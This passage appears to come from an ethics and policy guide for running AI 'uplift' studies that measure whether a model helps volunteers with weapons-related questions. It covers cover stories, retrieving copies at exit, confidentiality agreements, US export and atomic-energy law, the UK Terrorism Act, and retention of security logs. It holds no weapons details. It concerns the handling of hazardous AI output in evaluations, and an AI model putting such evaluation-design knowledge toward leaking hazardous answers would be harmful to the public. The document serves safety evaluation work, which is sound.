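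### What a cover story takes away

OpenAI's participants could decide beforehand whether they wanted to learn about biological threats. A volunteer who thinks she is testing a study assistant can't make that choice. Withdrawing her data afterwards doesn't remove what she learned, and she may have to keep it secret without ever having agreed to. Being free to leave at any time also protects her less, because she doesn't know what she might want to avoid.

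Concealment also makes it harder to take precautions before the session. Training on dual-use research would reveal the study's purpose. Criminal background checks and a strict non-disclosure agreement might make volunteers suspicious of a supposed trial of homework software. Researchers cannot warn participants against saving material if the warning has to explain why.

A cover story has one security advantage, since it won't attract people who want to learn about weapons. But researchers who describe the study openly can screen applicants, supervise them closely and get their informed agreement to keep what they learn confidential. For questions whose answers could really help an attacker, these protections seem more valuable than whatever a cover story adds to the measurement. A cover story is easier to justify when the researchers would be content for every volunteer to remember every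 answer.

### What researchers can do at the exit

Returning and deleting material deals with the most exact copies of the hazardous information. A photograph preserves details that people forget, and it can be shared widely. Before volunteers leave, the researcher should ask about paper, phones, email drafts, cloud storage and automatic backups, since a photograph deleted from a phone may remain online. Volunteers can delete any copies themselves while the researcher waits. Searching a volunteer's phone would invade their privacy and still miss copies on a second device. If the study owns the accounts, the team can close them without the volunteers' help, which is another reason to supply accounts as well as computers.

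Researchers have to rely on what volunteers tell them about any copies they have at home. They should give everyone a simple way to report a copy later, under the same amnesty they offered in the session.

A confidentiality agreement makes clear that participants must not share what they learned, and it gives the researchers a legal remedy if they do. But it works mainly on people who would have tried to cooperate anyway, and the threat of a lawsuit won't deter someone planning an attack. The agreement also doesn't bind anyone a participant tells. Suing may draw attention to the information, as the US government's 1979 suit against *The Progressive* did when it tried to block an article on hydrogen bomb design.

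An agreement that volunteers sign under a cover story is even weaker. In English and American law, a person who signs a contract because of a false statement can often cancel it. Researchers should therefore ask volunteers to sign again after the reveal, when they know what they are promising to protect. Some will refuse, and the team can't withhold the money they have earned or make them forget what they learned. It should record the refusal, ask them informally not to share the tasks, and let them go. A study that would be unsafe if five of its 120 volunteers refused to sign probably shouldn't use a cover story.

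The agreement should cover all the questions, answers and AI output, because listing only the sensitive items would show participants which ones matter. It should leave participants free to discuss the deception, talk to a doctor or lawyer, complain to the ethics board, and report wrongdoing to the authorities. It also needs a rule for information that becomes public. OpenAI published one of its five tasks as an example, and it would be unfair to forbid participants to discuss something the company had published.

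Every volunteer should also hear a plain warning, whichever arm she was in. For example:

> Please don't look further into today's questions, and don't share them or anything the assistant told you. This applies to everyone who took part, whatever they wrote. You don't have to avoid the subject if it comes up in a course or at work. If you find a note or a photo later, don't send it to us. Call the number on this card and we'll tell you how to get rid of it. If anybody presses you for details, you can say you agreed not to discuss them, and then call us.

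Such a warning may make some people more curious, and it can't stop them from searching, since much of the material may be public. But it does tell well-meaning people what to avoid, and many of them might otherwise look up an answer or post about it without thinking of the danger. The warning includes "Don't send it to us" because forwarding a photograph creates another copy.

The contact on the card will get practical questions as well as calls from distressed participants. A volunteer might ask what to tell an employer who runs security checks, or whether she can take a course on a related subject. The contact should be reachable after the project's funding ends, so the institution should provide a permanent office address and name the person responsible for answering.

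The team also needs to plan how it will respond to a participant who causes concern. Curiosity is a poor warning sign, because many people who have just heard that their session concerned weapons will ask whether their answers would have worked. Suppose one volunteer in 1,000 is dangerous, and a warning sign appears in 90% of dangerous people and 5% of the others. Among 10,000 volunteers, nine dangerous people and about 500 harmless ones would show the sign, so fewer than 2% of the people who showed it would be dangerous.

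A participant's conduct is better evidence of risk. Examples include refusing to hand over study material after a reminder, repeatedly trying to log back in, or saying they want to hurt someone. The debriefer should report such conduct to two named people, one who knows about security and one who looks after participants' interests. These two can start with a conversation, since most odd behaviour has an ordinary explanation. A specific threat of violence should go to the police immediately. The response shouldn't depend on whether the participant's answers were right.

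### Fair treatment of the people who took part

Nearly all of these volunteers will have done exactly what the researchers asked. The researchers chose the questions and supplied the tool, so the volunteers probably shouldn't bear most of the burden of making the result safe. But strangers who never agreed to that risk could be harmed. This justifies asking volunteers to accept minor inconveniences, such as returning material and keeping the tasks private, but not monitoring their accounts, restricting what they study, or putting their names on a watchlist.

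The terms should be the same in every arm, so that they don't reveal whose answers were worth protecting. If the researchers ask for volunteers' time after the session, they should pay for it. They should also give each volunteer a signed letter saying that she took part in an approved study, that the researchers chose the subject, and whom to call to confirm this. The letter shouldn't describe the tasks. It could spare her an awkward conversation with an employer, and in some countries it might help if the authorities question her.

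### Legal limits in the United States and the United Kingdom

A debriefing can come too late to prevent a breach of US export law, because disclosing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States already counts as an export under the Export Administration Regulations. This "deemed export" is treated as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, and it may require a licence. US citizens, permanent residents and certain refugees and people with asylum aren't foreign persons under this rule. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations contain a similar rule for technical data about military items. OpenAI doesn't explain why it recruited only US citizens and permanent residents, but this largely avoids the problem, though it excludes other people because of their immigration status.

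Published information falls outside the Export Administration Regulations, as does technology that arises from "fundamental research" and is intended for publication. An uplift team shouldn't assume that either exclusion applies. An AI's answer may combine published facts in a way that nobody has published. The research exclusion also doesn't cover work whose researchers have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons, so agreeing to keep the answers secret could remove that exclusion. A lawyer should look at the actual questions before recruitment starts.

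Nuclear weapons are a special case in the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" to include all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. The definition makes no exception for data that a private person or their AI works out independently. Communicating such data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can bring a life sentence, and communicating it with reason to believe it will do either can bring ten years in prison. It is doubtful how far the Constitution would let the government enforce this against private citizens who use public sources, and the *Progressive* case ended before an appeals court could decide. Given this legal risk, an uplift study outside government should avoid questions about nuclear weapon design altogether.

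British law can also apply to material a volunteer still has at home. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 it has also covered viewing such material online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. The offence concerns documents and records, including photographs and electronic files, so remembering information doesn't count as possessing it.

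A person with a reasonable excuse has a defence. Under the Act, this includes people who didn't know, and had no reason to believe, that the document contained such information, and people whose purpose was academic research or journalism. A volunteer under a cover story could probably rely on her ignorance. But once the researcher tells her what the study was about, she may have no excuse for keeping a photograph of her screen that she had forgotten. She might argue that she was taking part in academic research, but it is less clear that this would cover a company's study, or a copy that she keeps after the study ends.

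Researchers in the UK should therefore explain this part of the law just after the reveal and let volunteers delete any copies before they leave. Researchers should also get legal advice about their own position, since the answer key and the logs are records too. British export controls generally depend on where technology is going and what it is for, rather than on the nationality of the person who hears it. But a transfer inside the country can still need a licence if the person making it knows that the technology is meant for weapons of mass destruction abroad.

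### When a volunteer wants everything deleted

A volunteer who withdraws after the reveal may want the researchers to delete everything about her, but the security adviser may want to keep the logs because they record exactly what the AI told her. If someone later finds that the model revealed dangerous information, the researchers can use the logs to find out how many people saw it. The logs can also protect the volunteer by showing that she never saw an answer that has turned up online.

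Researchers often make promises that would rule out keeping a security log. In *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (2021), 22 people learned to work out how electronic hardware functions. The researchers told them they could withdraw at any time and that no partial data would be analysed or stored. That promise suits a study whose logs have only scientific value, but an uplift team that made it and then kept a security log would be breaking it.

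The best solution is to separate the research data from the security record before the study starts. If a volunteer withdraws, the team deletes her survey answers, background details, scores and written work, and removes her from the analysis. It keeps only a record of what the AI displayed to her, the prompts needed to make sense of it, and the times of her sessions, all under a code. Someone outside the research team holds the list that links codes to names. Two people must approve any access to the record, and only for reasons listed in the protocol, such as a suspected leak. Nobody may use it for a paper, or to train or test a model. A company will be tempted to use it for training or testing, because conversations with a model are useful for improving it.

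Before volunteers agree to take part, they have to know that the team will keep a record of their activity even if they withdraw. The consent form could say, "If you withdraw, we will delete your answers and leave you out of the results. For security, we will keep a locked record of activity on our system for two years and then destroy it." Many organisations keep security logs, so this wording doesn't give away the cover story. The debriefer should explain the real reason for keeping the record after the reveal. Two years is only an example, and the board should ask for evidence that the record will stay useful for the whole period the team proposes.

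European and British data protection law may allow a team to keep a security log even if a participant asks for their data to be erased. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions including legal obligations, legal claims, and research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. A security log doesn't fit the research exception very well, because its purpose isn't scientific. The team should identify its legal basis for keeping the log beforehand, and shouldn't call the log research data just to make it easier to keep.

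If the consent form promised complete deletion, the researchers should keep that promise unless the law requires them to retain something. They can explain the security concern and ask the volunteer to let them keep the AI's side of the conversation. If she says no, they should delete it. Removing her name and keeping the rest would still break the promise, and she already knows the researchers misled her once.
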